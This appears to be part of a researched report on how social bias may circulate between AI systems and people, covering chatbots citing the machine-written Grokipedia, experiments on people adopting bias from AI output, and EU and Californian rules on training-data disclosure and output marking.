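### Entries about social groups

The evidence on social groups comes from individual entries that journalists selected. heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* mentions reports of derogatory terms for transgender people and ideological justifications for slavery. PinkNews criticised entries that presented being transgender as a choice and a "social contagion". The Texas news site Chron observed that entries on the state's history tended to minimise the role of slavery.

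In November 2025, the Guardian described entries that revived ideas from scientific racism, including supposed skull measurements for different races. It also quoted an entry on Rhodesia that credited white minority rule with stability and higher incomes. Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here* found that the encyclopedia treated the "Great Replacement", the claim that other races are systematically replacing white people, more softly than Wikipedia does. Wikipedia labels the claim a conspiracy theory.

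These examples are serious, but reporters went looking for contentious entries, so they can't show how common such passages are. The March rewrite may also have changed some of these passages. Adair harshly criticizes Grokipedia's mistakes and prose, but thinks it adds context Wikipedia often lacks and can bring balance to some articles. DiResta and Robertson call many entries thorough and well structured. A fair estimate of social bias would need to compare a large random sample of Grokipedia's entries about people with Wikipedia's entries on the same people.

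### How a page gets into an answer

When a question seems to need outside information, a chatbot's software sends queries to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of pages. The software copies passages from some of those pages into the model's input. The model then writes an answer from the passages and from what it learned in training, usually with links to the pages. This process doesn't change the model's weights, so a passage will appear in the next user's answer only if the search finds it again.

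This makes the retrieval loop much faster than the training loop. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google & Bing Are Indexing Grokipedia* (2025) reported that the two search engines had indexed hundreds, if not thousands, of Grokipedia pages within a week of the launch. To affect a model through training, the same pages would have to enter a web archive, pass the developer's filters and then be used to train the next model.

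Retrieval is also easier to observe, because a link shows which page the chatbot used. But the link doesn't show which words came from the page, or whether a person or Grok first wrote them. If ChatGPT cites an entry that Grok copied almost verbatim from Wikipedia, it mostly passes on human text. Citation counts therefore overstate how much machine-written text moves between chatbots.

### Nine citations in the Guardian's test

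In January 2026, the Guardian asked GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, more than a dozen questions, and its answers cited Grokipedia nine times. Gizmodo asked ChatGPT similar questions and also got Grokipedia citations. heise contradicts these accounts, reporting that ChatGPT drew on Grokipedia without listing it as a source.

The citations appeared in answers about fairly obscure subjects. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers* lists Iran's political institutions and the Basij, an Iranian paramilitary force. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* adds the British historian Sir Richard Evans and the Iranian government's alleged ties to the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell. According to Dataconomy, the Guardian had already debunked the claims about Evans.

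ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia on the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 or on HIV/AIDS, two subjects on which reporters had found misleading entries. OpenAI's filters may have excluded it. A simpler explanation is that hundreds of well-known pages cover those subjects, so a new encyclopedia has little chance of ranking near the top. It has far less competition on the details of an Iranian institution.

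### How often chatbots cite it

A dozen or so hand-picked questions can't show how often chatbots cite Grokipedia. The larger counts come from Ahrefs, which sells data on search engines and AI tools and gave the counts to The Verge. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* reproduces the figures for ChatGPT, and Storyboard18 has the counts for the other tools. techyes' *Ai chatbots citing grokipedia*, a copy of The Verge's report, gives the numbers of prompts for those tools.

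| AI tool | Answers citing Grokipedia | Prompts | Citing answers per 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 263,000 | 13.6 million | 1,934 |
| Google Gemini | 8,600 | 9.5 million | 91 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 7,700 | 14 million | 55 |
| Google AI Overviews | 567 | 120 million | 0.5 |
| Perplexity | 2 | 14 million | 0.01 |

The last column matters more than the first. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in 1.9% of its answers and the English Wikipedia in about 21%. Gemini and Copilot had similar counts to each other and much lower rates than ChatGPT. AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, hardly cited Grokipedia at all.

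Even the 1.9% may be far too high for ordinary use. Another company, Profound, estimated that Grokipedia received only 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's citations per day. Ahrefs measured a share of answers rather than citations, but that would explain the gap only if the average answer had about a hundred citations or more. The gap is more likely due to the companies using different prompts. Ahrefs took its prompts from its own database, which isn't a random sample of what people ask.

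The 263,000 answers cited about 95,000 different entries, an average of fewer than three answers per entry. This fits the Guardian's impression that ChatGPT cites Grokipedia for obscure details. Jim Yu of the analytics firm BrightEdge told The Verge that chatbots use it largely for "non-sensitive queries", such as definitions. He said AI Overviews usually lists it alongside several other sources, while ChatGPT often lists it among its first sources.

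Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (March 2026) reported 356,200 citations of Grokipedia across AI tools, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of its search engine. Wikipedia had 24.9 million, about 70 times as many. But Ahrefs estimated that Wikipedia received 1,615 times as much traffic from search engines, so Grokipedia's share of AI citations was much larger than its share of search traffic. The only evidence that Anthropic's Claude cited Grokipedia came from user reports.

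OpenAI told the Guardian that ChatGPT "aims to draw from a broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints". It also said it filters out links associated with severe harms and shows users which sources informed an answer. Perplexity said it focuses on accuracy and source quality. Google had not commented when Storyboard18 published its report, xAI did not respond, and Anthropic declined to comment on the record.

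### A fall in the rankings and a frozen encyclopedia

Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026) reported on 10 February that Grokipedia was dropping quickly in Google's results after a peak in January. Peec AI, which tracks how often AI tools mention websites, found that ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews all began citing Grokipedia less at the same time. Peec AI attributes the drop in citations to the tools' dependence on Google's rankings and says that ChatGPT uses Google's search extensively.

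A shared cause explains the timing better than separate demotions by OpenAI and Google, though those are possible. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* reports that the decline continued after Google updated its ranking system in March, so Ahrefs' March total shouldn't be read as a current rate.

Grokipedia then stopped changing. DiResta and Robertson examined 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 pages and found no decisions on them after late April. In about 480 pages with archived copies from before and after 24 April, the text was identical. SpaceX first sold shares to the public on 12 June. Weeks later, its entry still didn't mention the sale, although several users had suggested adding it. A chatbot that relied on the entry would have omitted the sale too.

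The freeze also interrupted any feedback loop through Grokipedia. Other chatbots could still repeat its entries, but Grok was not revising them, so nothing those chatbots wrote could return to the encyclopedia. Updates resumed in September 2026. Monakhova reports in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* (on the Russian site RB.RU) that Grok had already checked the entries on Barack Obama and Musk.

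### Excluding a source

A company that runs a chatbot can block its search tool from using Grokipedia. The change takes effect with the next question and requires no retraining. To remove the influence of the same pages from a trained model, the company might have to retrain it without them. Grokipedia's fall in Google's rankings had an effect similar to a partial block, although Google's decision was about search results in general.

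A chatbot that blocks Grokipedia can still find a passage from it that someone has copied into a blog. The model may also repeat the passage without searching if it learned it in training. Excluding the whole site also removes accurate details that are hard to find elsewhere, which Adair considers one of Grokipedia's strengths.

OpenAI says it wants a range of viewpoints, and blocking an encyclopedia because of its politics would fit poorly with that aim. Unreliable sourcing is a better reason, because a company can apply the same standard to every site. Wikipedia's editors have deprecated Grokipedia as a source on these grounds, citing circular sourcing and claims that are hard to verify. A milder rule would let a chatbot use Grokipedia to find a document but require it to read and cite the document itself. Reading the document would have exposed the problem with the line about Feist's father,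 since an article from 2017 can't report a death in 2021.

### Whether bias travelled with the facts

The Guardian's test and Ahrefs' counts show that a machine-written encyclopedia can become a source for other companies' chatbots within months, but not that it passed social bias to them. The published examples from the test are factual claims about Iranian institutions, a company and one historian. The false claims about Evans show that an error moved from an entry into an answer, but they do not describe a social group. The reports also do not trace the criticised passages on transgender people or slavery into ChatGPT's answers.

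Taha Yasseri, a sociologist quoted by Trinity College Dublin, warns that citing sources like Grokipedia risks reinforcing existing biases and errors. The worry is reasonable but remains a prediction. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classifies the case as a hazard rather than an incident because the coverage reports no concrete harm.

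Bias is harder to trace than a factual error. A false date may appear on only one website, which makes its source obvious when a chatbot repeats it, but a flattering account of Rhodesia could come from Grokipedia, an old book or the model's training. To test Grokipedia's influence, researchers could choose entries that describe a group differently from Wikipedia and ask a chatbot about them many times, blocking its search tool from Grokipedia in half of the runs. Any consistent difference in the answers would come from Grokipedia.

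A complete loop would also require Grok to take in the slanted answers and make its next version of the entry more slanted. This is technically possible, since people publish what chatbots tell them and Peec AI says that Grok also uses Google's search. The citation counts only measure how often chatbots cite Grokipedia. Dated copies of its entries, together with the sources added at each revision, could show whether the chatbots' answers influenced later versions.

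## What people take over from biased machine output

Chatbots can repeat each other's biased text, but they write mostly for people. In the reader loop, people pick up a bias from that text and carry it into their own judgements and writing, which may later train another model. Experiments support the idea that people pick up bias from machine output when they judge faces, pictures of workers and political opinions. Fewer studies have tested stereotypes in text, and apparently none has tested how a model's stereotyped stories affect readers.

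### From people to an algorithm and back to people

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias through three steps. First, 50 participants each saw 100 groups of 12 faces for half a second per group and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time.

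The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers. It answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups, although again only half of them were sadder. The program exaggerated the bias because only 63% of the answers it was trained on were correct. When a picture gives little clue to the answer, a program trained to be right as often as possible scores best by favouring the more common one. To check this, the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of them "more sad", and it then answered "more sad" every time. When they trained it on correct answers with 3% switched, it reproduced the small bias without enlarging it.

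The same thing happens in Taori and Hashimoto's example of nurses and doctors, so the jump from 53% to 65% is weak evidence of how much a text generator that samples its words would exaggerate bias.

In the third step, 50 new participants, working alone, judged 150 groups of faces and showed no overall bias (49.9% "more sad"). They then judged 300 more, and each time they gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the program's differed. More importantly, the share of "more sad" among their first answers, which they gave before seeing the program's, rose from 50.7% in the first 50 trials with the program to 61.4% in the last 50. The average over all 300 was 56.3%, a rise of 0.84 standard deviations over their own baseline, conventionally a large effect.

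Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they did not train a second program on the new participants' answers. If a second program exaggerated the odds as much as the first, 61.4% would become about 73%. The experiment makes this further increase plausible for noisy yes-or-no judgements but does not demonstrate it.

### Human partners and the effect of a label

People who learned from other people did not exaggerate the bias. Another 50 participants studied 100 answers from the first group and then judged new faces. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly different from 53.1%. When a further 50 participants worked with those answers instead of the program's, their own judgements barely changed.

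This comparison mixes two differences. The human answers were less biased than the program's, and the participants knew that people had given them. The researchers therefore added two groups of 50 and misled them about who had given the answers.

| Who gave the answers | Who participants thought gave them | Rise in "more sad" over baseline | Switched when the partner disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
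| Program | Program | 6.4 points | 32.7% |
| Program | Person | 3.9 points | 16.8% |
| People | Program | 2.5 points | 31.8% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11.3% |

The program's answers leaned towards sadness by about 15 points and the human answers by about 5. Participants who believed they were working with a program adopted 42% of the program's bias and 52% of the human bias. Those who believed they were working with a person adopted 25% of the program's bias and 18% of the human bias. These ratios are rough because each group had only 50 people, but they suggest that merely believing the partner is a program about doubles the share of the bias that people adopt.

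Many readers of machine-written pages will assume a person wrote them. If the pattern holds for text, these readers would adopt some of the bias, but less than people who knowingly use a chatbot.

### Pictures of financial managers

The same researchers also tested a social bias with pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, about 44% of financial managers are men of any race.

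The 100 participants first completed 100 trials in which they saw six faces (a man and a woman from each of three groups: white, Asian and Black) and picked the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Half of them then viewed the generated images of managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, in 100 trials. The other half viewed abstract geometric patterns (fractals). Everyone then repeated the first task.

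White men were already the most common choice, and their share rose from 32.4% to 38.2% after participants saw the generated pictures. In the group shown fractals, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes differ by about 7 percentage points, or 0.46 standard deviations, and a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave the same result.

Like the image-search experiment on workers' ages, this one used pictures, not text. The comparison with a control group that saw fractals shows that the pictures of managers had an effect, but real photographs with the same share of white men might have had an equal one. The participants also knew that the pictures were supposed to show financial managers, so some may have treated them as a hint about the expected answer.

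### Character sketches written by GPT-3.5

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing invented text. Across four experiments, 782 participants looked at photographs of young white adults and chose character traits that fitted their first impression. Earlier raters had scored each trait by how strongly people associate it with men or women. A participant's bias was the difference between the average scores of the traits they chose for men and for women. Everyone judged 24 faces without advice, then 24 more with advice that supposedly came from an AI system.

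In two of the experiments, with 388 participants, the advice was a character sketch of about 30 words. GPT-3.5 wrote each sketch from three traits the researchers supplied and was not given any face, so the people it described were fictional. Participants became more biased than they had been alone when the sketches matched gender stereotypes, and their choices reversed the stereotypes when the sketches did.

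Participants' bias reached 51% of the bias in the stereotyped sketches in both experiments, and 45% and 40% of the bias in the reversed sketches. The gap was wider when participants saw single recommended words instead of sketches (46% against 29% in the larger experiment). Allan and colleagues conclude that stereotypes spread more easily than challenges to them. Part of this difference arises because the measure does not subtract participants' initial bias. Someone who ignored the advice would score above zero with stereotyped advice and below zero with reversed advice.

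The experiments show that people follow stereotyped text, but not that they learn from it. The sketches stayed on the screen while participants chose, and nobody tested them afterwards without advice. The researchers also picked the traits and gave every man in the stereotyped condition strongly masculine ones. GPT-3.5's ordinary descriptions would be less consistent, so their effect would probably be smaller.

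### Writing with a one-sided assistant

Writing tools affect people more directly than finished text does, because the tools' suggestions become part of what the user writes. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these users were twice as likely as people writing without help to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. In a survey afterwards, they were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

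*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a larger test, with two experiments and 2,582 participants. Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech led the study, which appeared in Science Advances in March 2026. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' views again moved towards the assistant's, by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, which adds that the shift occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text. Naaman also co-wrote the 2023 study, so this replication on new issues is not independent.

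Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased suggestions from writing assistants changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. Most people read a model's stories and biographies as finished text, so the effect of reading them is probably smaller than the effect of writing with an assistant.

These opinions concern policies rather than groups of people. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) tested gender stereotypes by having 414 people write short stories. Some wrote unaided, while others could choose from up to three suggested next words, as on a phone keyboard. The suggestions for each story either followed stereotypes (a doctor who is "he") or contradicted them (a doctor who is "she").

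In some scenarios, suggestions that contradicted stereotypes led to more counter-stereotypical stories, but writers overrode these suggestions much more often than stereotyped ones. Even when every suggestion contradicted the stereotype, no scenario produced more counter-stereotypical stories than stereotypical ones. Baumler and Daumé regard this as an upper limit on what a less biased tool could achieve, since a real product is unlikely to contradict stereotypes every time. The effects were weaker for personality traits than for the sex of people in a given job.

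If people resist a model that contradicts their stereotypes, they do not simply take over whatever it writes, which is some evidence against the reader loop. But the same resistance means that their stories would stay stereotyped after developers had corrected the model, and those stories could become training data too.

### Whether warnings help

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the newer autocomplete study's paper, reports that most participants did not realise their views had shifted. The researchers also tried telling people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, but Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

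A more pointed warning did reduce persuasion in a different setting. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the supposed benefits of rent control. Without a warning, their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. It fell by 0.86 points, an estimated 28% less, among those who had first read that the model was biased against their own party and had seen a picture of its maker's chief executive with a politician from the other side.

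Two differences may explain why this warning worked better. First, it named a direction of bias that people had a reason to resist, and both partisan warnings weakened persuasion more than a general note about bias in models. Second, ChatGPT was arguing openly, so people could argue back, and those who had read the strongest warning did so more. An autocomplete suggestion or an invented nurse contains no argument to rebut. However, the warning also made people less willing to accept corrections that most academic economists would endorse.

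### Stories that models retell

A model can also affect what reaches readers by retelling someone else's story. Psychologists study how stories change in retelling with transmission chains, in which each person retells the version they received from the last. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, repeated five such experiments with ChatGPT-3 in place of people. Like people, the model was more likely to keep details that fit gender stereotypes than details that didn't. If a story said that a woman baked a cake and repaired a lorry, for example, the model would be more likely to keep the cake.

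This is evidence that the model reproduced a human habit, and a summary that passes through several models could lose more of the unexpected details each time. But the model is now very old, and later systems may behave differently. Models also do not always retell things the way people do. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) mentions another study in which models, unlike people, had a strong tendency to produce factual information.

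A recent experiment used much longer chains but did not test stereotypes. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, gave Gemini 3.0 Flash an invented news article about library renovations and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI system. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps each. On average, 8.8 of 26 selected details survived, and most losses occurred in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to last, while quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt disappeared.

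The researchers then compared people who read original texts with people who read versions from the end of such chains. The second group found the text more credible and polished but remembered fewer facts from it. If retelling also removes details that contradict a stereotype, readers might put more trust in the version that lacks them.

### Children and other readers of model-written stories

Research on stereotypes in models' stories has so far measured the stories, not their readers. Finkley and colleagues counted the talking animals of each sex. Muthukumarana and colleagues found that bedtime stories for sons used words about assertiveness 18.9% more often than stories for daughters, and words about sociability 14.4% less often. They note that further evidence is needed to show that such differences narrow the options children see for themselves. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated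 Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) analysed about 150,000 children's stories from five models and found that larger models followed known human stereotypes more closely.

There are reasons to expect biased machine output to have some effect on children. Baumler and Daumé cite earlier work concluding that gender stereotypes in children's reading material shape their attitudes and behaviour. Glickman and Sharot suspect that children would adopt a system's biases more readily than adults because their knowledge is more flexible, but the groups in their own experiments had average ages between 28 and 40.

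The size of the effect is harder to guess. A child who hears one model-written story a week also hears stories from books, films and relatives, many skewed in the same direction. To isolate the model's contribution, researchers could give some families its usual stories and others the same stories with the characters' sexes balanced, then test the children's expectations some months later. The animal stories would suit this experiment well because their skew is much larger than the differences in word use between stories for sons and daughters.

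### Accurate advice, balanced text and lasting effects

People can learn both accuracy and bias from a program. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 120 participants estimated the percentage of dots on a screen that moved from left to right. They worked with three programs in turn. One always gave the correct figure, one overestimated it by 25 percentage points on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions.

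With the biased program, participants' own average overestimate grew from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The program with errors in both directions caused no significant bias, so the biased program's effect came from the consistent direction of its errors, not from inaccuracy alone. With the accurate program, participants' average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Practice alone doesn't explain this, because errors fell less with the other two programs. Participants believed the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence.

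Unlike the tasks with dots and faces, choosing an invented nurse's sex has no correct answer. The nearest equivalent to a correct answer is balanced or neutral text, and the evidence that it reduces bias is mixed. Neutral character sketches removed participants' bias in one of Allan's experiments, where GPT-3.5 mostly used the supplied traits word for word. In the other, where GPT-3.5 could paraphrase the traits freely, participants chose neutral traits less often and a significant bias remained.

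Biased advice does not always make people's decisions more biased. Baumler and Daumé describe an experiment in which people sorted biographies by occupation with help from gender-biased programs. Their decisions were less biased than those of the people or the program alone when the program was a neural network, but more biased than both when it was a simpler program based on word counts.

All of these tasks were artificial, which probably enlarged some of the effects. Judging 12 faces in half a second leaves people with little to rely on except the program's answers, and few people look at hundreds of pictures of financial managers in a row. But bias in the face and dot tasks grew with practice, so if the effects last, years of occasional exposure could matter more than one session.

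Little is known about whether these effects last. Glickman and Sharot did not retest their participants later, and they call for research on the question. Baumler and Daumé mention a result that weakens the case for the reader loop. In an experiment on bids for rental houses, explanations of a biased system's suggestions led people to make decisions that were more biased against Black hosts, but the effect did not persist once the suggestions stopped.

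## What European and Californian law require

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act contains a rule on feedback loops, which will apply in December 2027 at the earliest. It covers a hiring tool that learns from its own rankings, but not a chatbot whose stories end up in another company's training data. For ordinary chatbots, European and Californian law mostly require disclosure. Developers must state whether they used synthetic data, and in Europe they must also mark their models' output as AI-generated, but these rules do not require them to check the text for bias.

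### Systems that keep learning after release

Article 15(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, applies to providers, the companies that develop an AI system and put it on the market. They must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and take measures against any feedback loops that arise this way.

This duty applies only if a system is high-risk and continues to learn after release. High-risk uses include employment, education and law enforcement, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, and the category also covers some AI in regulated products. Nobody has to prove that the outputs are biased, because the article refers to "possibly biased outputs". The phrase "as far as possible" allows for a loop that the provider cannot fully remove.

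A hiring tool that retrains on its own rankings meets both conditions. If it ranks women slightly too low, employers interview fewer of them, fewer appear among the successful candidates in the next training set, and the tool may rank women lower still. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* also uses a hiring assistant to illustrate the rule, which leaves the remedy to the provider. The provider could, for example, ask employers to interview some applicants at random, so that the training data also covers people the tool would have rejected.

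The rule on loops would not cover the model in the résumé experiment by Guilbeault's team, because it scored applicants without any retraining. A tool that keeps the same weights but consults records of earlier hires, as the models did in the simulation with four villages, is harder to classify. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a feedback loop as a cycle from a model's output back to its input, which fits such a tool. However, Article 15 does not define learning, so it is unclear whether consulting old records counts as learning.

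The chatbot meets neither condition. Writing bedtime stories is not a high-risk use, and the chatbot need not learn from its stories. Another company's model learns from them after someone publishes them and a crawler copies them. If that company also sells a general chatbot, it has no duty under Article 15(4) either.

### Bias in the training data of high-risk systems

Article 10 applies to training data whether or not the system keeps learning. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", and to take appropriate measures against the biases they find. A provider that retrains its hiring tool in-house and sells the result as a new version would still have this duty.

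The EU AI Act's preamble warns that biases may "gradually increase" through feedback loops. The retraining experiments support this only partly, since bias grew in some and levelled off or shrank in others. A provider therefore cannot tell from a model's first version whether bias will grow or shrink in later ones, and would have to test each new version.

Many hiring tools run on a general model from another company, and the tools' providers may never have seen the model's training data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. A provider could use this agreement to ask about synthetic data.

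The amendments also let developers of other systems, including chatbots, process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity or health, if strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. The new article again singles out feedback loops, but it "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. Developers don't need this permission just to count the women among a model's invented nurses, because the nurses are not real people.

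### The dates after the 2026 changes

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates in the table come from the amending regulation, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the Commission's 2025 notice on training summaries.

| Rule | What it covers | Date |
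|---|---|---|
| Articles 10 and 15 | High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 10 and 15 | High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 53: training summary | New general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 53: training summary | Models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Article 50(2): marking | New systems that generate content | 2 August 2026 |
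| Article 50(2): marking | Systems released before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

If a hiring tool is already on the market before 2 December 2027, the rules will cover it only once its provider significantly changes its design. The regulation does not specify whether continued retraining is such a change. If it isn't, a tool could keep learning from its own rankings for years without coming under Article 15. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

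### What European training summaries reveal

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. Developers must state whether they created synthetic data for training and, if so, whether it was text, images, audio or video, and which models produced it. One stated aim of the summary is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and guard against discrimination.

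The section on synthetic data covers only data that the developer made or commissioned. If a crawler picks up a machine-written story, the developer reports it as ordinary web data. Developers must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type that they used. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. NVIDIA's 53 million personas would reach it only if they averaged about 5,700 tokens each. The summary excludes pages that a chatbot finds by search, unless the model learns from them, so it doesn't have to cover ChatGPT's use of Grokipedia.

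OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is an example of a completed form. OpenAI generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and some unnamed specialised models. It also used Common Crawl and pages that its own crawler had collected up to May 2026. OpenAI therefore deliberately trained Astra on earlier models' output, and probably also trained it on machine-written web pages without intending to. OpenAI mentions filters for quality, duplicates and safety, but none for machine-written text or social bias.

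Readers can follow the chain back another step through OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), but they cannot tell how much of Astra's data was synthetic. The template has only three size ranges for text, and OpenAI ticked the highest, "more than 10 trillion tokens", for all sources together. That answer is compatible with synthetic text making up 5% of the training data or 90%. In the earlier example of engineers, machine-written text lowers the long-run share of women by 0.2 percentage points at 5% and by 18.6 points at 90%.

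Many developers disclose less than the template requires. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that no provider had named the websites it crawled. The template requires large companies to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. OpenAI's later summary for Astra also lists only types of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

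### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish information about their training data since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since 2022 and available to Californians, including existing models that a company has substantially modified. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), developers must state whether they used "synthetic data generation". They can choose to explain why they needed synthetic data. Unlike in Europe, they don't have to name the models that produced it.

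The law defines synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data that shares some of its statistical characteristics. Biographies that a model writes from three human examples clearly fit this definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers stories that a model writes from a short instruction without examples.

The published statements are brief. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has one sentence on synthetic data: "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Anthropic's statement also mentions synthetic data, and Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) notes that neither company names its datasets. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is slightly more specific. It refers to "synthetic distilled data", which suggests that another model produced the data.

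Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect* reports that Google also published a statement by the deadline and that the law sets out no penalty of its own. xAI, the company behind Grokipedia, sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, according to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

### Whether marks survive copying and editing

Article 50(2) of the European Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. Since 2 December 2026, this has applied to older systems as well as new ones. A developer could use the marks to keep machine-written pages out of training data, instead of relying only on detectors that estimate from style whether a machine wrote the text. But the article does not require developers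 to look for marks or exclude marked text.

Some marks don't survive even simple copying. A label in a file's metadata, for example, disappears when someone pastes the text into a web page. A watermark in the choice of words lasts longer. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into two halves, then makes the tokens in one half slightly more likely. A detector with the key counts how many of a text's n tokens come from the favoured half. If that number is g, the score is

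z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4).

Unmarked text scores around zero and exceeds 4 by chance only about once in 30,000 texts. If 70% of a model's tokens come from the favoured half, a 200-token story scores 5.7, which is easy to detect. If an editor then changes enough words to remove half of the pattern, the favoured share falls to 60% and the score to 2.8. Even without editing, a text as short as 78 tokens, the average length of a biography in the experiment by Proskurina's team, would score only 3.5.

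These figures are illustrative, but they show why changing the threshold would not solve the problem. Even at a threshold of 4, a detector would wrongly flag about 10 million pages in an archive of 300 billion human-written ones. A lower threshold would catch more edited stories but also discard far more human writing. Translation or a thorough rewrite by another model could remove the watermark almost completely. People who run an open model on their own computers can switch the watermark off, and text from before the law took effect may not have one.

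Marks also don't show whether a text is biased, so a developer who excluded all marked text would lose stories with balanced characters along with the stereotyped ones. Visible marks might not protect readers either, because participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiment adopted more of the bias when they believed it came from a program.

### Trade secrets and what outsiders can test

Companies object to AB 2013 mainly because it has no exemption for trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* argues that forcing companies to disclose them could be a taking of property under the US Constitution. It also criticizes the law for leaving important terms undefined.

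So far, California's AB 2013 has not forced companies to reveal much. It requires only a "high-level summary" of training data, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first statements left out details that companies see as competitively sensitive. According to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*, the law's sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted consumers to be able to judge whether they have confidence in a system, but a single sentence about synthetic data hardly helps them do so.

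To protect trade secrets, the European template does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of their training data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that open-source developers disclose more than the large companies. Fuller summaries are therefore possible, although a company that gives its model away has less to protect.

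Companies also object to the cost of compliance. The EU partly accepted this argument when it postponed the high-risk rules, and the amending regulation describes the burden as heavier than expected. The delay gives providers time to prepare, but it also means that hiring tools can learn from their own rankings for at least 16 more months before the specific duty applies.

Outsiders can use current disclosures to decide where to look for a bias loop, but not to confirm one. Someone who has read OpenAI's summary could ask GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra for a thousand stories each about nurses, using the same prompts, and count how many of the nurses are women. If the share were higher in Astra's stories, synthetic text from the earlier models might be the cause, but only OpenAI could check this, by training versions of Astra with and without that text.

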